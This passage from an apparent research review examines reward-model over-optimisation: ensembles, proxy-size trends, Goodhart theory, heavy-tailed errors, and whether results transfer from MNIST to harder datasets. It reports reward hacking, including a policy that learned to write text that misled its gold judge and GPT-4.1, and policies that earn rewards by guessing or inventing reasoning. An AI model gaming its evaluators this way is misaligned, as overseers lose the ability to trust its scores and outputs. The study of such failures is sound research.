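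Larger proxies and larger datasets again gave higher gold rewards. However, the comparison is mostly between final gold rewards after a fixed amount of optimisation, not between peak gold rewards. Policies also changed more slowly when trained against the 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, so Coste and colleagues doubled its PPO run to 6,000 steps. After the same number of steps, a large proxy can look robust simply because the policy hasn't changed much.

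Individual proxies also vary a good deal around the averages. Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on the same exact labels, changing only the random seed. The proxy with the highest validation loss did not over-optimise, while others with lower losses did. This counts against the 2022 suggestion that held-out loss predicts robustness, at least when the losses are close together. Comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10 would therefore require more than one proxy per dataset, because the seed alone could determine whether a decline appears.

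### Combining several reward models

The main purpose of the experiment was to test ensembles, which combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of several reward models. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i \qquad R_{\text{uncertainty}} = R_{\text{mean}} - c\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_k)$$

where $c$ sets the penalty for disagreement. Suppose four reward models give an answer 2 points and the fifth, by mistake, gives it 7. The mean is 3, the worst score is 2, and with $c = 0.5$ the uncertainty-weighted score is 1. A second answer gets 2.5 from all five. The mean prefers the first answer, and the other two rules prefer the second.

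Under best-of-n, ensembles of five reward models raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single proxy with exact labels, and by about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no over-optimisation within 12,500 samples, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which greatly reduced the gold reward. This is roughly what would be expected if a KL penalty works like stopping early, as Gao and colleagues found.

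The benefit persisted as the proxies grew. With noisy labels and best-of-n, answers chosen by the uncertainty-weighted ensemble beat those chosen by single proxies 61% of the time at 7 million parameters, 58% at 44 million and 74% at 1.3 billion. Combining reward models evidently corrects some errors that a larger reward model still makes.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained reward models from T5, a family of language models, on human annotations for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with their source. They pretrained five networks with different seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each network five times per task. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each size. The table gives the reward models' average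 accuracy on held-out data.

| Reward model size | Reddit summaries | Assistant answers | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| 770 million | 69.3% | 68.5% | 88.3% |
| 3 billion | 71.4% | 69.2% | 91.3% |

Testing claim 3 (that size has the same effect on every dataset) requires applying the same networks at the same sizes to several tasks, and few other experiments do this. Going from 220 million to 3 billion parameters raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on Reddit summaries but only 2.5 on assistant answers. Predicting the second gain from the first would therefore have overestimated it by more than a factor of two. However, accuracy gains are only indirect evidence about over-optimisation.

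Reward models with nearly equal accuracy behaved differently once a policy optimised against them. On both the Reddit and assistant tasks, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 answers was best. Reward models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same answers, even at the largest size.

With PPO, the scores from a larger T5 reward model sometimes fell while the proxy reward rose. This happened most with single reward models, but also often with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining. Those whose members had different pretraining were the most robust, and over-optimised only at the smallest size. The best-of-n runs stopped at n = 64, which is 3.2 nats, so they were unlikely to show a fall.

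Eisenstein and colleagues also evaluated the PPO policies with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on the reward data. This evaluation showed more over-optimisation than the one with the larger T5 model, which was trained on the same data as the proxies. Gold scores may therefore peak too late when the gold model is closely related to its proxies.

No ensemble removed the errors that all its members shared. On the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after training with an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post. On the factual task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims is rarely wrong. So over-optimisation took different forms even between two kinds of summary.

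Ensembles looked much better in Coste and colleagues' experiments because the labels came from a model and the noise was random. Training on random errors probably leaves each reward model with somewhat different mistakes, which show up as disagreement within the ensemble. If people consistently favour slightly longer summaries, every member learns to score length highly, and there is no disagreement to penalise. An image experiment with a gold model and random label flips would resemble the easier case of random errors.

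Running five reward models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists variants that need less, including one shared network with several output layers and a single reward model made by averaging the weights of several models.

### Mathematics

Math problems don't need a gold model, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. In a small, informal experiment, Zephyr, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, wrote many solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. The proxy was a classifier trained on about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. For problems outside the classifier's training data, best-of-n picked the solution that the classifier scored highest. As n increased, the share of correct answers often went up and then down.

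This is useful support for claim 1 because the proxy and the measure of truth can't share errors the way two reward models can. But the results are preliminary, and a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning.

In a variation on the experiment, a small change to the proxy substantially reduced the share of correct answers. The modified proxy combined the weak classifier's score with a small negative weight on a stronger model's score, so it favoured wrong solutions when the weak classifier scored the options similarly. The weak classifier still scored the selected solutions almost as highly as before, so the experiment would have missed most of the drop in accuracy if that classifier had been the gold model.

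The mathematics task also makes it easy to see where a best-of-n curve comes from. Line up the solutions by proxy reward, as in the derivation of the KL formula, and let $g(u)$ be the share of correct ones at position $u$, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. Accuracy under best-of-n is

$$A(n) = \int_0^1 g(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

If $g$ rises all the way to 1, accuracy never falls. A lasting fall requires solutions near the very top to be worse than those slightly below them. At n = 10,000, the curve depends mostly on the top few hundredths of a percent of solutions, and an experiment that stops at n = 100 samples very few of these. Any formula fitted to small n is therefore a guess about those solutions, whether the dataset is easy or hard.

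*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theorem that would limit how the true reward can change as optimisation increases. Under what the paper calls very general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction or reverses direction exactly once. The only condition on the true reward is that it is bounded.

With best-of-n, at least, a single hump does not seem guaranteed on every dataset. Suppose that, when solutions are ranked by reward model score, the bottom half are wrong, those from the 50th to the 90th percentile are right, those from the 90th to the 99.9th are wrong, and the top 0.1% are right. Accuracy is then 40% at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 50 and 95% at n = 3,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The example is contrived, but the gold score for the sponge riddle in the 2022 experiment also fell and later recovered. Averaging over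 many prompts usually hides such patterns, so the single hump is probably best understood as typical of averages.

### Sudden falls in control tasks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied four simulated control tasks: directing self-driving cars, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards by hand, each differing from the true reward in a known way. For each proxy, they trained policies of many sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

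For five of the nine proxies, larger policies ended up with a lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden.

One of the sudden drops occurred in a task where cars join a motorway from a slip road. The true goal was a short average journey, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small policies let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Policies above a certain size stopped their cars before the junction and kept them there. The many cars already on the motorway then moved faster, which raised the average speed even though the cars on the slip road were stationary.

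In the insulin task, the true reward fell gradually. The proxy measured only the risk to the patient's health, while the true reward measured the patient's expected cost. Larger policies reduced the risk by giving more insulin, which cost more than the hospital visits it prevented.

An example with invented numbers shows how a jump arises. Suppose merging earns a proxy reward of 10 at every policy size, while blocking the slip road earns 8 for a small policy and more for a larger one that times it better. Policies merge until they are large enough to earn slightly more than 10 by blocking, and then they switch. At that size the proxy reward hardly changes, but the true reward drops at once from the value of merging to the value of blocking.

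Below the threshold, no policy blocks the road, so the true rewards of those policies don't show how bad blocking is or at what size it begins. A smooth curve could fit all of them perfectly and still miss the drop. Pan and colleagues therefore warn that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety. In their experiments, the proxy reward also rose quickly at the transitions. This rise might serve as a warning, but a developer would normally take it as a sign of improvement.

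Their results also depended on how they increased optimisation. One Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. With this proxy, making the policy larger did not lower the true reward, but training it for longer did, after an initial period in which the proxy and true rewards both rose. A researcher who varied only the policy's size would have concluded that this proxy was safe.

A high correlation between proxy and true reward did not prevent over-optimisation either. The two were still positively correlated for most fully trained policies, including some whose true reward had fallen.

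These results don't transfer directly to learned reward models. A handwritten proxy contains a fixed mistake, such as measuring speed instead of journey time, that preference data can't correct. A learned proxy usually improves with more data and parameters, which makes a scaling trend in proxy size possible. Pan and colleagues also varied the size of the policy, while the best-supported trends in language concern the size of the proxy. The ink reward on MNIST and the file-size reward for generated pictures are closer to handwritten proxies.

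Whether a trend is smooth or jumps also depends on the optimiser. With a fixed proxy, best-of-n can't produce a very sharp jump as n increases. If a rare bad strategy ranks highest under the proxy, its share of the selected outputs rises from 10% to 90% only as n grows about 22-fold (about 3 nats). Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because once the policy finds a high-scoring strategy, training can make it common within a few updates. Smooth best-of-n curves on MNIST would therefore be weak evidence that reinforcement learning curves on the same dataset are smooth.

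### Reward models that reason before scoring

Many recent reward models write out an analysis before they give a score. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that longer reasoning improved accuracy on RewardBench at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Longer reasoning can therefore make a reward model more accurate without making it larger.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested these reward models in training. Their gold model was gpt-oss-120b, an openly available reasoning model, which scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on these scores, then used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

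Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge, across judge sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, had over-optimised severely by the end of training. Larger judges generally delayed the fall in gold score and raised its peak. This matches the 2022 trend, even though the models were newer, the training algorithm was different and the gold model was much larger. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

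The gold reward of policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the policy with the most striking results and found that it did not answer the requests well. It had learned to write text that misled the gold model into giving high scores, and the same kind of text also misled GPT-4.1, which judges a separate benchmark.

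The gold curve in this case shows no over-optimisation, although any human reader would see it. Replacing people with a gold model works only while the policy cannot exploit the gold model too. The late, rapid rise also looks like the sudden changes in the control tasks, so abrupt shifts in strategy are not limited to handwritten rewards.

Raychev and colleagues had found roughly the opposite ranking: judges that gave only a verdict usually led to better stories than judges that reasoned first. The two experiments differ in their tasks, training methods and gold models. Raychev and colleagues' gold model gave verdicts without reasoning, while Liu and colleagues used a gold model that reasons and trained their judges to imitate its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out that imitation stage, their reasoning judges led to over-optimisation like the others. In both experiments, the judges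 that worked more like the gold model led to higher gold rewards, so a judge's apparent robustness may come partly from its resemblance to the gold model.

How long a judge is trained matters, as well as what type it is. In a side experiment, Raychev and colleagues trained policies with successive versions of one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The version from step 250 (79.2% accurate) produced better policies than the version from step 300 (82.3% accurate). Anyone comparing datasets would have to decide when to stop training each reward model, and the most accurate version isn't always the right choice.

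Learned reward models are no longer the only source of rewards for language models. For mathematics and code, developers can reward answers that pass an automatic check, which has worked very well for training reasoning. But Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a check on the final answer ignores the steps that led to it, so a policy can earn the reward by guessing or by inventing its reasoning. Where no direct check exists, Liu and colleagues describe learned rewards, from human or AI feedback, as still the main method. Learned reward models remain important for images because it is hard for a program to check whether a picture looks good.

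The table compares the experiments on language and control tasks.

| Experiment | Task | Proxy | Measure of optimisation | Did true or gold reward decline? | Size trends tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | following instructions | learned, 3 million to 3 billion | KL divergence; n up to 60,000 | yes | proxy, policy, data |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Reddit summaries | implicit in the policy, 1 to 6.9 billion | KL divergence | yes | policy and proxy together |
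| Coste and colleagues | following instructions | learned, 7 million to 1.3 billion | KL divergence; n up to 12,500 | yes with PPO; with best-of-n, mainly when labels were noisy | proxy, data |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | two kinds of summary; assistant answers | learned, 220 million to 3 billion | KL divergence; n up to 64 | yes with PPO, most often for single proxies | proxy |
| Informal mathematics experiment | MATH problems | learned classifier | n | often | none systematically |
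| Pan and colleagues | traffic, epidemic, insulin, Atari | nine handwritten rewards | policy size, training steps, detail of actions and observations | with larger policies, for five of nine proxies, suddenly for four | policy |
| Raychev and colleagues | short stories | learned judges, 0.6 to 14 billion | training steps | yes, with larger falls for reasoning judges | proxy, policy |
| Liu and colleagues | general requests | learned judges, 1.7 to 14 billion | training steps | yes without reasoning; with reasoning, the policy misled the gold model | proxy |

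## Why might harder data change the trend?

Harder data could change the trend in two ways. The proxy may improve more slowly with size, which would stretch the trend without changing its shape. The proxy may also make mistakes on different kinds of output, which can determine whether the gold reward starts to fall at all. Theory gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. Which outputs the proxy gets wrong probably matters more, but no published study appears to have compared this across image datasets.

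### What "harder" can mean

A dataset can be hard because its images vary in many ways, it has many classes, its labels are noisy, or only a large network reaches a low error on it. These properties often occur together, but each could affect over-optimisation differently.

The intrinsic dimension of a set of pictures is the number of independent ways in which they vary. If photographs of the same cup differ only in the cup's rotation and the brightness of the lamp lighting it, their intrinsic dimension is two, however many pixels they contain.

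Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this number from the distances between similar pictures. In a cloud of points with dimension $d$, doubling the radius around a point takes in about $2^d$ times as many neighbours. In high dimensions, a point's tenth-nearest neighbour is therefore hardly farther away than its first. If $T_j(x)$ is the distance from picture $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate $\hat d$ is given by

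$$\frac{1}{\hat d} = \text{average of } \log\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}$$

The average is over all the pictures and every neighbour closer than the $k$-th. The result depends on the number of neighbours, $k$, so the table gives the range for $k$ between 3 and 20, along with the best test accuracy that Pope and colleagues list for classifiers at the time. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

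| Dataset | Numbers per picture | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Best accuracy (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 99.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 99.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 11–23 | 93.51% |
| ImageNet | about 150,000 | 26–43 | 88.55% |

Pope and colleagues tested the method on artificial pictures from a generator with only 10 free inputs, and it gave estimates of about 10. They also trained networks to tell two dog breeds apart in generated pictures. The networks needed more examples to reach the same test error when the generator had more free inputs, but enlarging the pictures made little or no difference. Pixel count, the most obvious difference between MNIST and ImageNet, is therefore a poor guide to how hard a dataset is to learn.

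The gap in estimated dimension between the real datasets also shrinks under equal conditions. When the researchers resized all the images to 32 × 32 and took two classes at a time, the estimates were 15 to 22 for ImageNet and 11 to 18 for CIFAR-10. The number of examples needed mostly rose with dimension, with some exceptions when examples were few. Pope and colleagues conclude that dimension is not the only thing that matters.

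CIFAR-100 shows that the number of classes affects difficulty separately from dimension. Its estimated dimension is slightly lower than CIFAR-10's, but the best classifier makes about ten times as many errors on it. CIFAR-100 has more classes to confuse and a tenth as many examples of each.

The number of classes in a dataset matters to a reward model only if the gold reward depends on the class. A gold reward for brightness would be easy to learn on ImageNet, while one for elegant handwriting might be hard to learn on MNIST. Difficulty depends on both the dataset and the gold reward, so ranking datasets by classification accuracy may not show which ones make preferences harder to learn.

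Researchers can add label noise to any dataset without changing its images. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, flipping a quarter of the labels made over-optimisation visible under best-of-n, so a difference in label noise alone could make over-optimisation look different on two datasets.

The model size needed for low error depends on all these sources of difficulty. It is probably the most relevant measure for a trend in proxy size, but finding it requires the expensive training on the hard dataset that researchers hoped to avoid.

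### How dimension could slow the benefit of a larger proxy

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, give a simple argument linking dimension to model size. Suppose a network learns a smooth function of $d$ variables by cutting the space into small regions and fitting a flat surface in each.

1. With $N$ parameters it can afford about $N$ regions, so each has a width of about $s = N^{-1/d}$.
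2. A flat surface misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to $s^2$.
3. Squaring this gives a loss proportional to $s^4$, which is $N^{-4/d}$.

The logistic loss behaves the same way, apart from a constant that reflects noise in the labels. ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, so the picture is reasonable, though Sharma and Kaplan call it a conjecture. Halving the width of the regions cuts the loss to a sixteenth but requires $2^d$ times as many parameters.

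Researchers tested a prediction of how quickly loss falls with model size by training networks to imitate other networks that used between 2 and 19 inputs. The loss fell at close to the predicted rate. A simple image classifier on CIFAR-10 also matched the prediction well, but the trends on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a dataset of house numbers were less clear.

The rate $4/d$ is better read as a lower limit on how fast the loss falls. For GPT language models, the loss fell as $N^{-0.076}$, which corresponds to a dimension $d$ of 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90. The loss can fall faster than $4/d$ predicts if the task breaks into simpler parts. When Sharma and Kaplan added a function of three inputs to a function of six, the rate depended only on the six-input function, even though the combined data had nine dimensions. A gold reward that adds up separate qualities, such as sharpness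 and the right number of animals, might also be easier to learn than its total dimension suggests.

Putting Pope and colleagues' estimates for $k = 10$ into the formula illustrates what it would mean for proxies.

| Dataset | Dimension used | Fall in loss from a model ten times larger | Increase in size needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12 | 54% | 8 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 31% | 76 times |
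| ImageNet | 43 | 19% | about 1,700 times |

The direction of this effect is more believable than its size, because these numbers almost certainly overstate the slowdown. Pope and colleagues measured the dimension of the pixel data, while the theory concerns the features that a trained network extracts, which usually have fewer dimensions. For CIFAR-10, Sharma and Kaplan cite earlier measurements of about 8 dimensions inside more powerful networks, and an error rate that falls roughly as $N^{-0.5}$. That exponent matches the theory's prediction of $4/8$ and is three times the one that the pixel estimate gives.

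The theory also predicts that performance keeps improving up to larger model sizes on harder data, because the logarithm of the largest useful size grows with $d$. Gao and colleagues used proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters for language, but on MNIST all of these might be above the largest useful size. Finding a size trend on MNIST would then require much smaller networks.

If $\beta$, the coefficient for the erosion of gold reward, followed prediction error, even the shape of its trend could differ between datasets. Over a thousandfold range of sizes, $N^{-0.076}$ falls by 41% and stays close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of $N$, which is compatible with the approximately logarithmic trend from 2022. With the MNIST exponent of 1/3, the fall over the same range would be 90%, and more than half of it would come in the first tenfold increase. A straight line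 fitted to the smaller proxies would then greatly overestimate the improvement from the larger ones.

### The step from prediction error to over-optimisation

That last calculation relies on a separate, doubtful inference that over-optimisation rises and falls with prediction error. Sharma and Kaplan's argument is about average loss on new examples similar to the training ones. Optimisation selects outputs that the proxy scores unusually highly, and a proxy can be right on average but wrong about those outputs.

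Experiments on language models support this doubt. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds a likely reason. Some reward models that accurately judged answers from an existing dataset were much less accurate on the policy's own answers. These models trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

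Larger images may well also give an optimiser more ways to fool a classifier, even though image size hardly affects how many training examples the classifier needs. If real digits vary in about 12 ways but a picture has 784 pixel values, an optimiser can change the picture in hundreds of directions that no training example covers. A cropped ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 pixel values. This matters less if the optimiser is a generator that always draws plausible pictures, because its pictures stay near the real ones.

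Harder pictures also have more features for a proxy to miss. Gao and colleagues point out that extremal Goodhart can occur when a proxy ignores a feature that the gold reward depends on. Judging digits may require only the shape and thickness of the strokes, while judging photographs may involve anatomy, lighting, perspective and whether the picture matches the request. A proxy of fixed size would probably miss more of what matters in photographs than in digits.

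### The simplest case never turns down

The effect of average error alone is easiest to see if the proxy and gold rewards are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. With both scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,

$$\text{gold} = \rho \cdot \text{proxy} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\cdot \text{noise}$$

where the noise is independent of the proxy. Choosing the highest proxy reward does nothing to the noise, whose average stays at zero. The best of 1,000 independent normal draws averages 3.24, so the selected output has an expected gold reward of $3.24\rho$ standard deviations.

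| Correlation $\rho$ | How often the proxy picks the better of two outputs | Expected gold reward, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 3.21 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 2.27 |

The middle column comes from the formula $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. A proxy that is right 75% of the time, about as often as human judges agree with one another, still delivers 70% of the possible gain.

If harder data only lowered $\rho$, trends would transfer almost perfectly, because every dataset would have the same curve multiplied by its own $\rho$, which one could estimate from ordinary outputs. But the gold reward would then never fall, because the expected maximum keeps growing with n.

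One might expect a decline once the error depends on the gold reward, since independence is an unrealistic assumption. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, show that dependence isn't enough if everything is still jointly normal. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Cov}(\text{gold},\text{error})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error}) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{gold},\text{error})}$$

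points of gold reward. This is positive whenever the gold reward varies more than the error. It can be negative if the error is larger and tends to be high when quality is low, in which case the gold reward falls from the start. The relation is a straight line either way, so a rise followed by a fall requires errors of another kind.

The same paper shows that the correlation between proxy and gold rewards among the selected outputs shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, even while the gold reward keeps rising. Almost no correlation among the top-scoring pictures is therefore not enough to show over-optimisation.

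### Errors with heavy tails

Heavy-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are rare but not exponentially rare, can undo the whole gain. Formally, an error $X$ has a heavy tail if, for every $t > 0$,

$$e^{tx}\,P(X > x) \to \infty \quad \text{as } x \to \infty$$

When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large. If the proxy's error has a heavy tail and the gold reward doesn't, an extreme proxy score almost always means an extreme error. If the error and the gold reward are also independent, and the error's tail is regular and sufficiently heavier than the gold reward's, outputs with extreme proxy scores are on average no better than ordinary ones.

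A KL penalty might seem to prevent this by keeping the policy near its starting point. Kwa and colleagues prove that it need not. Take all outputs whose error exceeds some large $t$, and make them just common enough to appear with probability $c/t$. The average proxy reward rises by about $c$ or more, and the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,P(X>t)}$$

Suppose we want to raise the average proxy reward by $c = 5$ points, and choose $t = 1{,}000$. If $X$ has a heavy tail, with $P(X > t) = t^{-3}$, this requires a KL divergence of only about 0.07 nats, and a larger $t$ requires even less. If $P(X > t) = e^{-t}$, it requires about 5 nats, however large $t$ is. With the heavy tail, 99.5% of the policy's outputs are as before, so average quality hardly changes while the proxy reward can rise without limit.

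Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, possibly with real improvement. The problem can't occur with a bounded reward, such as the probability that Wu and colleagues used in RewardDance.

Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for text that one open reward model would overrate. The best example they found scored only about 1.9 points above typical answers. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points on average, but its KL divergence would be more than 13 nats. This is evidence against heavy tails in that reward model, though a better search might have found more extreme cases.

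If one dataset gave heavy-tailed errors and another didn't, the gold curves would differ in form, not just in their coefficients. There don't seem to be any measurements showing that harder data gives heavier-tailed errors, though it might if it contains more unusual cases.

Dependence between error and quality can also make heavy tails more harmful. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors occur mainly on low-quality outputs. Strict selection then pushes the expected gold reward to its minimum instead of back to its average. The reward falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so one can't rank datasets by danger from their error tails alone.

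### Light-tailed errors in the wrong place

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, so they suspect that dependence between error and quality explains the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

They give an example in which the proxy's error depends on quality but isn't heavy-tailed. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about unusually good or bad outputs, but it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to those with quality between −1 and 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality.

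As selection gets stricter, the calculated average quality of the selected outputs rises and then falls. It is 0.74 for the top third by proxy reward and 0.31 for the top 3%, because ordinary outputs with large positive errors crowd out the good ones. Under extreme selection it slowly climbs back towards 1, since the better ordinary outputs need smaller errors to get a very high score. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly state that it goes to zero, but the example still supports their main point that light-tailed, unbiased errors do not guarantee continued improvement.

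*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an even simpler case, with only five possible outputs. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. Proxy C, which is not in the paper, makes the comparison fairer because it is as accurate as A but makes its main mistake elsewhere.

| Output | Chance under the starting policy | Gold reward | Proxy A | Proxy B | Proxy C |
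|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The best-of-n results can be worked out exactly. If $F_i$ is the total chance of drawing output $i$ or anything with a lower proxy score, best-of-n returns $i$ with probability $F_i^n - F_{i-1}^n$, where $F_{i-1}$ is the total for the next lower output. The expected gold rewards are:

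| n | Proxy A | Proxy B | Proxy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

With proxy A, the gold reward rises and then falls below its starting value, while with proxy B it falls immediately. Ordinary validation would catch B, which picks the better of two different outputs only 21% of the time. But A and C are both right 94% of the time, and their gold rewards are nearly equal at n = 2, so the early part of the curve doesn't reveal that A will fail. As Wahi notes, a class of mistakes can be too rare to affect a judge's measured agreement with the labels and still come to dominate the optimised policy.

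Limiting the optimiser helps only against some mistakes. Wahi also tried a method that could shift the probabilities in only one direction and by a limited amount. Under proxy A, it couldn't put all the probability on the rarest output, so it finished with a gold reward of 0.60. Under proxy B, it finished at 0.04.

A reward model for MNIST is probably right about nearly all ordinary digits, so its serious mistakes should be on strange images that a digit generator rarely produces. A reward model for ImageNet could also misjudge common images. That might make the gold reward peak earlier or rise less from the start, but confirming this would require checking where the errors are.

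### Why every dataset might still share one formula

There is also a good case that the form of the trend doesn't depend on the dataset. Aouad and colleagues suggest that optimising a reward amounts to using noisy comparisons to choose among normally distributed rewards. Their theory doesn't include pixels or intrinsic dimension. The dataset affects its predictions only through the spread of gold rewards, the share $p$ of possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt, and the amount of label noise relative to that spread.

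All three affect only the constants. The spread sets the units, so it drops out once gold rewards are standardised. Label noise lowers the theory's guaranteed gain but leaves the formula and the upper limit unchanged. The share $p$ has a small effect because it is inside a logarithm.

If we treat each class as a prompt, and assume that comparisons within one class teach the proxy nothing about the others, then $p$ is one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for ten classes and 0.001 for a thousand. With 100,000 comparisons, the upper limit on the gain is about 4.5 standard deviations for ten classes and 3.3 for a thousand. Having a hundred times as many classes lowers the limit by only 27%.

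Some evidence suggests that the trends keep the same form across language experiments. The formula for the gold peak still fitted when a third of the labels were wrong, and the 2022 reinforcement learning formula also fitted the win rates that Rafailov and colleagues measured without a separate reward model. But neither experiment used images, and changing the method or the amount of label noise is a smaller step than moving from digits to photographs.

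However, this theory doesn't cover the decline, which depends on where the proxy is wrong. The five-output example shows how much that can vary between equally accurate proxies. It is therefore reasonable to expect datasets to share a formula for the rise or the height of the peak, but much less safe to expect them to share one for the decline.

### When the proxy is too good to show the effect

An easy dataset can also make over-optimisation hard to detect. The best MNIST classifiers of 2021 misclassified 16 of 10,000 test digits. If a reward model for digits matched its gold reward about as closely, there would be very little over-optimisation to measure.

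Suppose $\rho$ is 0.99 for a small proxy and 0.995 for a larger one. In the jointly normal case, best-of-1,000 gives expected gold rewards of 3.209 and 3.225. The difference of 0.016 standard deviations is smaller than the standard error from averaging over 100 separate selections, which is about 0.04. Detecting it reliably would take several thousand selections for each proxy. With fewer, a researcher would probably report that proxy size makes no difference on MNIST, although halving the remaining error might matter a lot on a harder dataset.

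A gold reward with a ceiling makes this worse. If it measures whether a digit is legible, and 99% of the generator's digits already are, optimisation can raise that share by at most one percentage point. The proxy would also give most of these digits nearly the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that the more a reward model's scores vary across the starting policy's outputs, the faster both proxy and gold reward rise in training. A policy trained on almost equal scores may hardly change, so a run of ordinary length could end long before any decline in gold reward.

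The proxy may still have serious flaws that the experiment doesn't expose. If the generator draws a badly overrated picture once in a million attempts, one will appear in about 0.1% of best-of-1,000 selections and 6% of best-of-60,000 selections. Nguyen and colleagues found such pictures for every digit by changing pixels directly instead of sampling from a generator. The proxy could therefore fail completely under a stronger optimiser even if its best-of-n curve on MNIST is flat.

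## What can a safety measurement on a simple benchmark show?

A simple benchmark can show that a failure is possible, help explain its cause, or disprove a general claim. It is a poor basis for estimating numbers on a harder task, such as how far a developer can safely optimise. Nobody appears to have run the same over-optimisation experiment on easy and hard image datasets, so the best available evidence comes from studies that measured other things on both.

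### Robustness to attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images it still labels correctly when the attacker can change each pixel by up to a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. The attacker resembles a policy optimised against a reward model because both search for inputs that a trained network gets wrong.

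Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained classifiers to resist such attacks. For each training image $x$, an algorithm looks for the permitted change that hurts the network most, and the network then learns from the changed image $x'$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta, x')\right]$$

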